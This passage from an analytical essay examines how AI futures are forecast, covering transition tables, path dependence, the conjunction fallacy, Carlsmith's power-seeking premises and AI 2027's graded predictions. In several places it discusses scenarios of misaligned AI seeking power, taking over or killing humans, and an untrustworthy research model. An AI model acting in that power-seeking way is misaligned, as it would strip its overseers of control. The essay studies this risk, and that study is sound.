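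Other recent work has some parts of a state-transition model. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw arrows from early failures to three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. They insist that each arrow needs its own argument, since evidence that an AI could cause a disaster isn't evidence that humanity couldn't recover. But they decline to estimate the probabilities that a transition table would require.

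*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a model with transition probabilities and two absorbing states, one in which humans have shut an AI down and one in which the AI has permanent control. At each step, the AI can keep working and risk shutdown or accept a penalty to take over. The model covers a single confrontation and assumes that a takeover attempt always succeeds.

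Economists have mostly used game theory, in which the players' incentives determine what happens next. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose whether to race or pause. The result depends on how they weigh the risk of catastrophe against falling behind. The paper identifies four "strategic worlds", including Preemption, in which both countries race even if they accept that this will probably end in ruin, and Trust, in which both would prefer a joint pause but each fears the other would keep racing. These worlds are different sets of incentives, so they don't form a sequence of historical stages.

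*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to a state-transition model. Its state consists of the capabilities of two AI firms and a safety threshold that rises at a constant speed. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. While it is above, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and generally becomes more likely the further its capability is above the threshold. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from a complete pause to full speed.

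The two main patterns of behaviour for the firms are racing and pacing, which means holding back so that safety can keep up. Of these, only racing makes sense for both firms if the risk is low, and only pacing does if it is high. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This makes the race row of a transition table hard to fill in. Two worlds could have the same technology and risks, but one could keep racing while the other slowed down because its firms had different expectations. The table would need to include those expectations in the state.

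### When the route matters

Expectations are one example of a more general problem called *path dependence*, in which what happens next depends on how the present state was reached as well as on what it is. A slowdown that follows a treaty may differ from one that follows a disaster, because the treaty brings inspectors and working relationships between governments, while the disaster may bring only temporary fear.

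Jedlička argues that early technical and political choices have lasting effects on AI development. One of his examples is the difference between open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, and closed systems that people can use only through the developer. A slowdown is less effective if it begins after a powerful model's weights are public, since nobody can recall all the copies.

A pause can also change the race that follows it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an 18-month period of rapid AI progress that has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe at full speed. If developers pause for 12 months at the start, what safety researchers learn multiplies all later risk rates by 0.356. The chance of catastrophe during the race falls to about 39%, and the small risk during the pause brings the total to 40%. The paper takes the 40% figure from an example by the AI Futures Project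 and uses it to calculate how much researchers must learn during the pause. A table with a single race state could not represent this change, because it would give the world the same prospects before and after the pause.

The remedy is to split the slowdown state in two. For example, instead of leading to a single slowdown with probability 0.2, a race could lead to a treaty slowdown or a disaster slowdown, each with probability 0.1. Each year, both kinds still have a 0.7 chance of continuing and a 0.05 chance of a bad lock-in. But the treaty slowdown has a 0.2 chance of a good lock-in and a 0.05 chance of relapse, compared with 0.1 and 0.15 for the disaster slowdown.

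These numbers average out to the original slowdown row, and the chance of a good ending from a race is still 45%. From a treaty slowdown, however, it is 74%, and from a disaster slowdown it is 56%. The original table's 65% is wrong for both. The split also matters for the diplomatic campaign. If its extra five percentage points are all treaties, the chance from a race rises to 48.9%, compared with 46.5% if the extra slowdowns all follow disasters. (These figures count only how the future ends, not the people whom a disaster would kill on the way.)

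An author can merge two states without error exactly when both have the same chance of moving to each state outside the pair. The two slowdowns fail this test because they differ in how often they relapse and how often they end well.

Splitting states makes the table larger. With *k* temporary states and two endings, each row has *k* + 2 entries. Each row must add up to 1, so its last entry follows from the others, and the author has to estimate *k*(*k* + 1) numbers in all. That is 6 numbers for two temporary states, 12 for three and 110 for ten. If the author keeps splitting until each state is defined by the complete history leading to it, no two paths can meet, and the model becomes a tree again.

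Sometimes a modeller can avoid this by adding a quantity to the state that summarises the relevant history. Blanco and colleagues' resource stock is one such quantity, because a civilisation's remaining resources reflect what it has used since its last restart. The distance above the safety threshold works similarly in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A pause that begins at the threshold is safe immediately, but one that begins far above it stays dangerous until safety catches up.

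The forum series uses splitting in one of its models, which numbers each state by how many catastrophes civilisation has already been through. The number matters because the first rebuilders would find much less coal and oil than their ancestors did, and later ones would have less of other materials too. If each rebuilding is harder than the last, leaving usable resources for successors becomes more important. A nuclear war that destroys those resources would then be worse than a pandemic that kills as many people but leaves buildings and machines behind.

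Ismam, a forum contributor with an actuarial background, built a model of existential risks with one ordinary state and eleven absorbing ones, such as nuclear war and unaligned AI. He argues that the risks he can think of are essentially memoryless. He concedes that a long period of 3°C warming might be more dangerous than a brief one, but expects the effect to be very minor. He may be right about asteroids, since that risk doesn't depend on human history. The argument is much weaker for AI, where the danger depends on what people have built, published and agreed.

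### Chances that change with time

The race example also assumes that the table is the same every year. This is unlikely for AI, because more capable systems should make lock-in easier. Suppose that nobody can lock anything in for the first five years, so each state's chance of lock-in is added to its chance of staying the same, and that the original table applies from the sixth year. The chance of a good ending from a race then rises from 45% to 56%, only because the world has more time to leave the race before anything becomes permanent. By the end of the fifth year, it has a 55% chance of being in a slowdown.

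Actuaries face the same problem because death rates rise with age, so they use a rate for each moment instead of a fixed probability for each year. Ismam applies this method to Ord's estimates, which give nuclear war and climate change the same 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century. He assumes that the nuclear risk peaks around 2050, while the climate risk doubles every ten years. Under these assumptions, nuclear war is slightly more likely to be the catastrophe that happens, at 0.095% against 0.088%, because its risk comes earlier and there is less time for another catastrophe to happen first.

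The difference can be much larger over a short period. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, if the risk stayed at its level at the end of the 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe within one month would be about 70%. Spreading the same total risk evenly over the 18 months would give about 7% a month. A government using the average would greatly overestimate how much time it had to react at the end.

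An author can allow for such changes by writing a separate table for each year or by making the entries depend on how capable AI is. Both options require estimating more numbers, and for AI futures there is very little evidence to base those estimates on.

### Numbers without past cases

In other fields, researchers can count transitions because many machines have worn out and many patients have recovered or died. *Recent advances in data-driven methods for degradation modelling across applications* (2025) explains that Markov models can help predict how long a machine will last or how a patient's illness will develop. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests states such as "operational", "minor failure" and "repair" for a technical system, and represents the introduction of AI by changing the relevant entries in the table.

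Individual AI agents also produce enough data to fit a state-transition model. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a transition table to records of agents carrying out tasks, with success and failure as absorbing states. It tests whether the records support the Markov assumption and reports when they don't.

No one can run these tests on the race example, because no world has yet gone from an AI race to a lock-in. Even if the yearly chance were a steady 5%, researchers would need to observe about 475 years of racing to estimate it with a standard error of one percentage point. Modellers therefore have to rely on judgement, and some say so. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which also uses the AI Futures Project's figures of 75% and 40%, warns that its numbers "describe a scenario" and are not estimates of catastrophe risk.

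As with the steps in a scenario tree, multiplying average chances is a mistake when success at one step is evidence that the next will succeed. A commenter on Ismam's model points out that Ord's estimates already include uncertainty about the underlying rates. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be zero or 20%, a table that uses the 10% average gives a 35% chance of surviving ten years, but the correct figure is 55%. After ten safe years, we should be about 90% confident that the risk is zero, so the forecast depends on the past even though the actual risk is constant.

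The next table shows how much one wrong entry can affect the results in the race example. Each row changes one yearly probability by five percentage points and adjusts the probability of staying in the same state so the probabilities still sum to one.

| Entry changed | Old value | New value | Good ending, starting from a race | Good ending, starting from a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.0% | 65.0% |
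| Race to good lock-in | 0.05 | 0.10 | 52.2% | 67.4% |
| Race to bad lock-in | 0.15 | 0.10 | 52.9% | 67.6% |
| Race to bad lock-in | 0.15 | 0.20 | 39.1% | 63.0% |
| Slowdown to good lock-in | 0.15 | 0.10 | 40.6% | 56.3% |
| Slowdown to bad lock-in | 0.05 | 0.10 | 39.6% | 54.2% |

If one expert put the yearly chance of a bad lock-in during a race at 10% and another put it at 20%, they would disagree by about 14 percentage points on the chance of a good ending. That gap is about five times the benefit of the diplomatic campaign, so neither expert's overall figure deserves much trust.

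The choice between the policies is less sensitive to these errors. If the world is already in a slowdown, better inspections remain the better policy under all five changes, by about 2 to 4 percentage points. If the world is still racing, the diplomatic campaign is ahead by less than one point under four of the changes. The two policies are exactly equal under the other change, which lowers a slowdown's chance of ending well each year from 15% to 10%. If that chance is only 5%, inspections are slightly better from a race too, at 35.0% against 34.6%.

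## How far a detailed path can be believed

A transition table states each guess as a number that readers can see and change, while a story like *AI 2027* presents its guesses as events, such as spies stealing a model, a whistleblower leaking a memo, or a committee voting. Each event can make the next one more believable, but by the product rule, each added event can only lower the probability of the whole story.

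### Why detail persuades

In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment they had run in July 1982 with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work, so they should have been hard to mislead. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the superpowers would suspend relations that year.

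The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension, because the suspension happens whenever both do. But the average estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension. (These are geometric means, which are less distorted by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.) The forecasters made the same mistake about oil. They put the chance of a 30% fall in American consumption at 0.22%, but the chance of both that fall and a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%.

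Tversky and Kahneman call this error the *conjunction fallacy*. They suggest it happens because people who read a cause and its effect together tend to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. Suppose an invasion had a 1% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 40% chance of leading to a break in relations. The chance of both is 0.4%, but people think of the 40%, which raises their estimate.

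Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The second group may have learned from the question that an invasion was a plausible cause of a break. If so, the first group had failed to imagine an invasion, and the second group made no mistake in logic. This criticism doesn't apply to another of the experiments, in which 115 students saw both statements side by side. They were asked whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of the students, 58% chose the second.

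Other critics think people misread such questions. A plain "heart attack" may sound like "a heart attack but not over 55" when it appears next to "a heart attack and over 55". Tversky and Kahneman also tried a version in which one man had the heart attack and an unrelated man was over 55, and the error rate fell to 29%. Misreading should have affected both versions, so it may explain some of the errors but probably not the drop. The causal link between age and heart attacks seems to matter too.

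People sometimes judge a detailed story to be more likely than a single part of it. Later researchers confirmed that people make this error much less often when they count cases instead of judging a probability. A reader of *AI 2027* can do this by picturing 100 possible futures and counting those in which AI takes over by 2030. Only some of those will also contain a stolen model, a leaked memo and a 6–4 vote.

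Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group tended to think the result it had imagined was more likely. The effect depends on how easy the event is to picture. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, people who tried to imagine catching a disease with vague, hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

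The scenario *AI 2027* is very easy to picture. Eli Lifland, one of its co-authors, says in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, that a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument does. He credits much of *AI 2027*'s success to Scott Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The rewriting probably led more people to finish the story, but it added no evidence that the story would come true.

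### When many steps make an outcome look too unlikely

Following a single sequence of events can also lead to the opposite error. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge by scenarios are too ready to expect a plan to succeed through a series of likely steps rather than fail in one of many unlikely ways. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, it fails about 40% of the time, even though each step is unlikely to fail.

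Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a single route underestimates how likely the outcome is, because it leaves out every other route to that outcome. The estimate is also too low if the analyst treats the steps as independent when some make others more likely.

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplied to about 2%. Trump won, which doesn't by itself prove the estimate wrong, since 2% events sometimes happen. But the later chances should have been higher than 50%, because a candidate who survives three stages has shown strengths that will help in the fourth.

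Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) has a similar structure. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided one route to a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, capable AI systems that plan and understand the world strategically | 65% | 65% |
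| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, thought the result was far too low. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argued that survival requires many things to go right, and that any one failure could be fatal.

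The estimated chance of catastrophe depends heavily on whether the listed conditions are required for catastrophe or for survival. Suppose an analyst names four conditions and gives each a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones hold. If catastrophe requires all four, its chance is 24%. If survival requires all four, the chance of catastrophe is 76%. The analyst can't choose between these by taste, because whether each condition is necessary is a factual question.

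Some of Carlsmith's six premises are hard to avoid on any path to catastrophe. For example, no AI can disempower humanity unless someone is able to build it. But catastrophe could happen even if some of the other premises are false. A careless company might release a misaligned system even if an aligned one would have been easy to build, contrary to the third premise. Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises leaves out such paths.

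In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes can double the result. Raising the two premises at 40% to 57%, for example, brings the product to about 10%. An analyst who hesitates to give high probabilities would be even further off. If six premises each deserve 95%, their product is 74%, but cautiously giving each one 80% yields 26%.

How readers should correct their estimate therefore depends on the claim. Other routes to the same ending don't make it more likely that events will unfold as *AI 2027* describes, and readers should trust that story less than they are inclined to. But the story is only one of many routes to a takeover by misaligned AI, so the claim that such a takeover will happen could be true even if every detail of the story is wrong.

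Lifland similarly says the team tried to make the main points of the scenario, such as government involvement and misalignment, match what it thought most likely, and then filled in details it knew were improbable. For example, the AI systems in the story come to value resources, and other things that are useful for almost any goal, for their own sake. He recalls giving that particular set of goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

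### The trouble with the likeliest next step

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next. A writer who always picks the most likely answer will produce a future with unrealistically few surprises. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month of something "super crazy". In any given month, the best guess is that no such event happens, so it never enters the story. But over five years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%. He thinks the scenario probably has too few of these surprises, though he says including more would have made it easier to criticize.

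The likeliest path can also be much faster than a typical one. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, pointed out about *AI 2027* that the most likely path is not the median one. Suppose that progress requires five steps, each of which has a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 18. The likeliest single path has no delays, so it is also the fastest possible. It takes 30 months and has a probability of only 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The median future has two delays and takes 54 months.

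Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Many readers missed the difference. On 31 December 2025 the team published longer forecasts, and the Irish Examiner's story *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* presented the change as a move away from 2027. It also quoted Kokotajlo's reply that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start. The scenario's title surely added to the confusion, as Lifland acknowledges.

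### *AI 2027* compared with events

A dated story has the advantage that readers can check it against events. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its own scenario, AI 2027, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It concluded that the quantities it had predicted were advancing at about 65% of the pace in the story. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. It judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace.

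| Subject | Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the results. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. AI Futures Project prefers the lower figure obtained by averaging over categories, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power and would otherwise dominate. Within a category, the result can also depend on which forecast the graders compare against. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from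 the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which contained an error.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, was more favourable. It found that every prediction timed for August had essentially come true by the end of September, so events were only about a month behind. It also noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. Several were also easy to make. AI Futures Project concedes that its description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when the story came out. Other predictions are too vague to grade. A reader of the self-assessment made this complaint about the claim that companies would update their models "frequently".

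The team's forecasts changed direction during 2026, and they refer to different milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI that such a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
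| February 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of arrival before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the update's authors expect it in 2027 |

The second row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter, but they felt more confident because their evidence had improved.

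That confidence lasted less than three months. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate (plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, they had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. They now see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows development.

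The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but did not move as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline instead of a possibility.

The scenario ran ahead of events in February and five months behind them in November, so it hasn't been consistently right about speed. The two results aren't directly comparable, because February's covers a range of measures and November's covers only AI's contribution to research. But that contribution was one of the measures the team marked as behind the scenario's schedule in February.

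Less detailed forecasts didn't do better. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who had published his own forecast in March 2025, compared several groups' expectations with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Those who overestimated it were mostly company leaders, and they did so only slightly. A reader who dismissed *AI 2027* as too specific to be useful and relied on the public's expectations instead would probably have been further from the truth about the next year and a half.

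### What the record doesn't test

We can't tell from these results whether a committee would vote to slow down, or what would happen if it did. The scenario's vote takes place in October 2027 and its final disaster in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can check how often forecasters who say 70% turn out to be right.

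Good predictions about revenue don't make up for this. The odds of one ending against another change only if the evidence is more likely on the way to one of them:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence given ending A) / P(evidence given ending B)

Suppose a reader thinks the race ending is twice as likely as the slowdown ending. Both endings share the same story up to the vote, including the prediction of $18 billion of revenue in 2025. Whatever the actual revenue was, it is equally likely under both endings, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at two to one.

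Some early evidence is relevant to the branch. In the story, OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals gives it some room to slow down. In reality, the leading companies were within about two months of each other, closer to Veld's version of the story, where rivals are a month behind. A company with such a small lead has less time to investigate a suspicious model before a competitor overtakes it.

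Lifland and his co-authors are unsure about the endings. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI in full control would kill all humans at under 50%, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would take very little of such an AI's resources. If the chance of AI takeover were 40%, for example, and extinction followed half the time, the chance of extinction would be 20%. Yet most readers remember extinction from the race ending. He also says in AXRP's interview that the team didn't think much about the exact length of the gap between superintelligence, at the end of 2027, and the killing in 2030.

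He is no more confident in the slowdown ending. The team tried for some time to write a good ending that would hold up even if alignment needed more than two or three months, but couldn't find a believable way for governments to cooperate for that long. He agrees that humanity is luckier in the published ending than it should expect to be. This is useful evidence of how difficult the team thinks the problem is, but it reflects what they could imagine, and no event has yet tested it.

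### Futures that are too smooth

Authors can also go wrong by leaving out every sudden change. *Global Discontinuity* (2023) criticizes scenarios for the environment and world development for this, and calls their tendency to extend present trends the *continuity bias*. It defines a discontinuity as a lasting change in how society or nature works, as opposed to a shock after which everything returns to its former course.

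The main example is a set of emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2000, which explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios. In the 1990s, by contrast, the Global Scenario Group used three kinds of future: *Conventional Worlds*, which keep today's basic structure; *Barbarization*, in which societies break down; and *Great Transitions*, in which they change for the better. Most later studies stayed close to the first kind, especially in their numerical projections.

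*Global Discontinuity* gives four reasons why researchers pay little attention to surprises. Many researchers assume that change is gradual, or hope that surprises will cancel out in the long run. Scientists dislike speculation. Governments take part in many of the studies and must agree on the results, so the scenarios stay within what is politically acceptable. And researchers prefer models they can fit to past data, but such models can't represent a break with the past. These explanations come from the authors' experience, not from a survey. After its reviewers raised the point, the paper also acknowledges that planners in business and the armed forces may pay more attention to surprises.

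The paper goes further and calls continuity arguably the least plausible future. That seems right if it means a century with no major break, because small risks accumulate: a 3% monthly risk becomes an 84% risk over five years. But any particular break may still be unlikely. A study that replaced its smooth scenario with a specific pandemic in a specific year would now include a major break, but probably the wrong one.

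Nearly all the upheavals in *AI 2027*, including its intelligence explosion, come from AI. A financial crisis or an unrelated war could interrupt the supply of money or chips, but neither plays a role in the scenario. Lifland's worry about critics resembles the paper's point about scientists' dislike of speculation. Both give authors a reason to leave out events that they believe are likely as a group, because each one would look foolish on its own.

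### Forecasts that change what they predict

A weather forecast has no effect on the weather, but a forecast of an AI takeover may lead people to prevent one. Suppose that the chance of takeover is 60% if nobody publishes a warning, and that every percentage point in a published forecast reduces it by half a point. If *f* is the published probability, the actual probability is

P = 0.6 − 0.5*f*

Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if no one publishes a forecast, and publishing one lowers that chance by half the published figure. A forecast of 60% would then be wrong, because publishing it would lower the chance to 30%. Only a forecast of 40% would be accurate, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A higher forecast would do more to prevent the disaster but would overstate the risk. If no disaster follows, observers can't easily tell whether the warning was mistaken or effective.

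*AI 2027* has a stated goal of predictive accuracy, but it is also meant to change what happens. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. If governments took this advice, the November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would probably fail, which its authors would welcome.

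Forecasters can avoid some of this difficulty by stating a condition, as Lifland and colleagues did when they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the example above, the forecaster would publish "60% if nobody changes course". A reader can then tell a warning from a prediction that the warning will fail. But if a slowdown does happen, the condition is false and nobody can score the forecast.

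Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that expects its rivals to race has more reason to race itself, so a convincing story about an unstoppable race could intensify one. Some people also worry that AI systems trained on stories about misaligned AI might learn to behave like the characters. AI Futures Project rejected this concern in a July 2025 post titled *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

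### How end-state lists compare

End-state lists avoid most of these problems because they claim much less. The four-cell list of superintelligence and human survival covers every possible world, so it can't be wrong. It has no dates to get wrong, and no invented spies or votes to make one cell feel more likely than it is. Tegmark's longer descriptions are more vivid, so imagining them may well make them seem more likely too, but he doesn't ask readers to believe that any one of them will happen.

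Events can hardly ever show that a list like Tegmark's twelve worlds is wrong, so its author seldom learns anything from them. By contrast, Kokotajlo and colleagues knew after a year that they had overestimated one company's lead and the speed of progress on a coding test, and they could change those parts of their model.

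## Choosing what to do with end states and with paths

A list of end states may be little help to someone making a decision, even if it can't be wrong. The argument for using path models instead is that people can't choose a final world directly. Their actions only make particular next steps more or less likely, and to choose between actions, they need to know what each one would change. Path models show this, unlike end-state lists, so they are more useful for deciding what to do.

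People can almost never choose a final world directly. A government can't order Tegmark's Protector God world, but it can pay for inspectors or forbid a training run, and the consequences then depend on what companies and other governments do. The exceptions are decisions made so late that they settle the outcome. When Tegmark's Omegas choose whether to hand control to Prometheus, each option leads almost directly to one of his worlds, so they could choose well with little more than his list of worlds.

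People can also sometimes choose an action without knowing what it would change. An oil company, for example, can make an investment that is profitable in every market it can imagine. Few AI policies are good in every scenario. A treaty that slows development is valuable if AI would otherwise take over, but wasteful if AI would have been safe anyway.

### Why path models need valued endings

A tree of possible paths doesn't show which branch to prefer. To get a recommendation from it, decision theorists use *backward induction*, which starts at the endings and works back to the present. The analyst first gives each ending a value. Where chance or other people decide what happens next, the analyst averages the values of the continuations, weighted by their probabilities. Where the decision-maker chooses, the analyst keeps the value of the best option:

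V(chance point) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ × V(continuation *i*)

V(decision point) = the largest V among the options

Suppose a committee must vote to race or slow down, and the chance of AI takeover is 70% after a vote to race and 30% after a vote to slow down (both figures are invented). Continued human control is worth 100 after a race and 80 after a slowdown, because slowing down delays the benefits, and takeover is worth 0. The expected value of racing is then 0.3 × 100 = 30, and the expected value of slowing down is 0.7 × 80 = 56.

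Now suppose one member, like the people Tegmark mentions who hope for a more deserving successor, thinks a world run by AIs would be worth 90. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 100 = 93, and slowing down is worth 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 80 = 83. Racing scores higher whenever a member values takeover above 65, so the committee's members could agree about every probability in the tree and still vote differently.

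Path models still need a list of end states, because backward induction starts from the values of those states, which people work out by comparing the states with each other. The list also has to be as detailed as the tree requires. If some takeovers kill everyone and others leave people comfortable, the committee can't score its branches with a single entry called "AI takeover".

### When nobody knows the probabilities

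A sceptic can reply that this depends on made-up numbers. In the race and slowdown example, one disputed entry changed the chance of a good ending far more than either policy did. If the probabilities are unknown, the tree may add only false precision.

Often, however, a decision depends only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold. If *x* is the chance of takeover after a vote to slow down, and takeover is still worth 0, then slowing down is worth 80(1 − *x*). Racing is worth 30, so slowing down is better whenever *x* is below 62.5%. Members whose estimates of *x* range from 20% to 50% can vote without settling their disagreement. If their estimates range from 50% to 70%, the tree doesn't settle the vote, but it does show that *x* is the number they should try to learn more about.

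This reply doesn't help with branches that nobody has thought of. If a committee never considers that a spy might copy the model's weights, its calculation will omit that risk, however precise the result. So it can be worth choosing actions that leave room to change course, even when the calculation favours committing at once.

### Acting now or waiting

Some uncertainty shrinks with time. Suppose a company has a new AI model that could take over its research. Using the model now is worth 100 if it is trustworthy, which has a probability of 0.6, and 0 if it isn't, for an average of 60. The company could instead keep its older model, which is worth 40. If it waits and investigates, it will learn which case holds and can then pick the better model. Waiting is worth

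0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76

minus the cost of the delay, so it pays if the delay costs less than 16.

The calculation starts with the later choice, because the value of an investigation depends on what the company would do with each result. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Using the new model now | Waiting, before its cost | Highest cost at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
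| None | 60 | 76 | 16 |
| There is no older model to fall back on | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The investigation is right only 80% of the time | 60 | 65.6 | 5.6 |
| An untrustworthy model does harm worth −100 | 20 | 76 | 36 |

In the last row, the best immediate choice is the older model, worth 40, so the limit is 76 − 40 = 36. The row without a fallback shows that information has no value if it can't change what the company does.

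Suppose a competitor might overtake the company during the investigation, leaving both options worthless. Even if the delay has no other downside, waiting is better than acting now only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 21%, because 0.79 × 76 is about 60. In *AI 2027*, the safety team and its opponents disagree partly about this risk, because Agent-4 looks untrustworthy but the rival DeepCent is two months behind.

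### Working back from a goal

Backcasting, which the energy researcher John Robinson named in 1982, helps planners work out how long they can wait before starting the steps needed to reach the future they want. They start from that future, ask what would have to be in place just before it, and repeat the question until they reach something people can do today. For example, a country that wants no coal power in 2050, and whose coal plants run for 40 years, has to stop opening them in 2010 or expect to close some early. Planners who only projected the trends of 2010 forward might not have noticed that deadline.

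Backcasting shows only that a route to the goal exists. A coherent chain of steps can still be very unlikely because nobody has a reason to take them. Planners therefore also need to know which early events would make the goal more or less likely.

### Finding the questions that matter

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute tested a method for finding such events. Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their view of the risk from AI, then turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, depending on how each question turned out.

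A question is informative if its answer would move the forecast a lot on average. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%. One event has a 10% chance, and the forecast would rise to 32% if the event happened and fall to 2% if it didn't. The average change is 0.1 × 27 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.4 percentage points. Another event has a 50% chance but would move the forecast only to 5.5% or 4.5%, an average change of half a point. The first event is far more worth watching, even though the second is harder to predict.

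Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. So the most popular questions are probably not the best for tracking this risk. But eight people is a small sample, and they judged informativeness by their own beliefs about 2100, which nobody can check for decades.

An informative event also isn't necessarily one that a government should try to cause. Suppose half of possible worlds are dangerous and half are fairly safe. In the dangerous worlds, frightened governments sign a treaty 80% of the time, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 30%. In the safer worlds, governments sign one 10% of the time, and it lowers the chance from 5% to 4%. Catastrophe then follows in 27% of the worlds with a treaty and 11% of those without one, even though the treaty helps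 in both kinds of world.

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask conditional questions about the effects of decisions, such as how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic strategies. They point out that officials can learn little from a 20% forecast of some event about whether a particular action would change that probability, and they suggest this is one reason officials have made little use of forecasts. The treaty example shows how conditional questions can mislead. Forecasters have to estimate what would happen if a government adopted a policy in the world as it is, not how things usually go in worlds where governments adopt it.

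### Changing course on a signal

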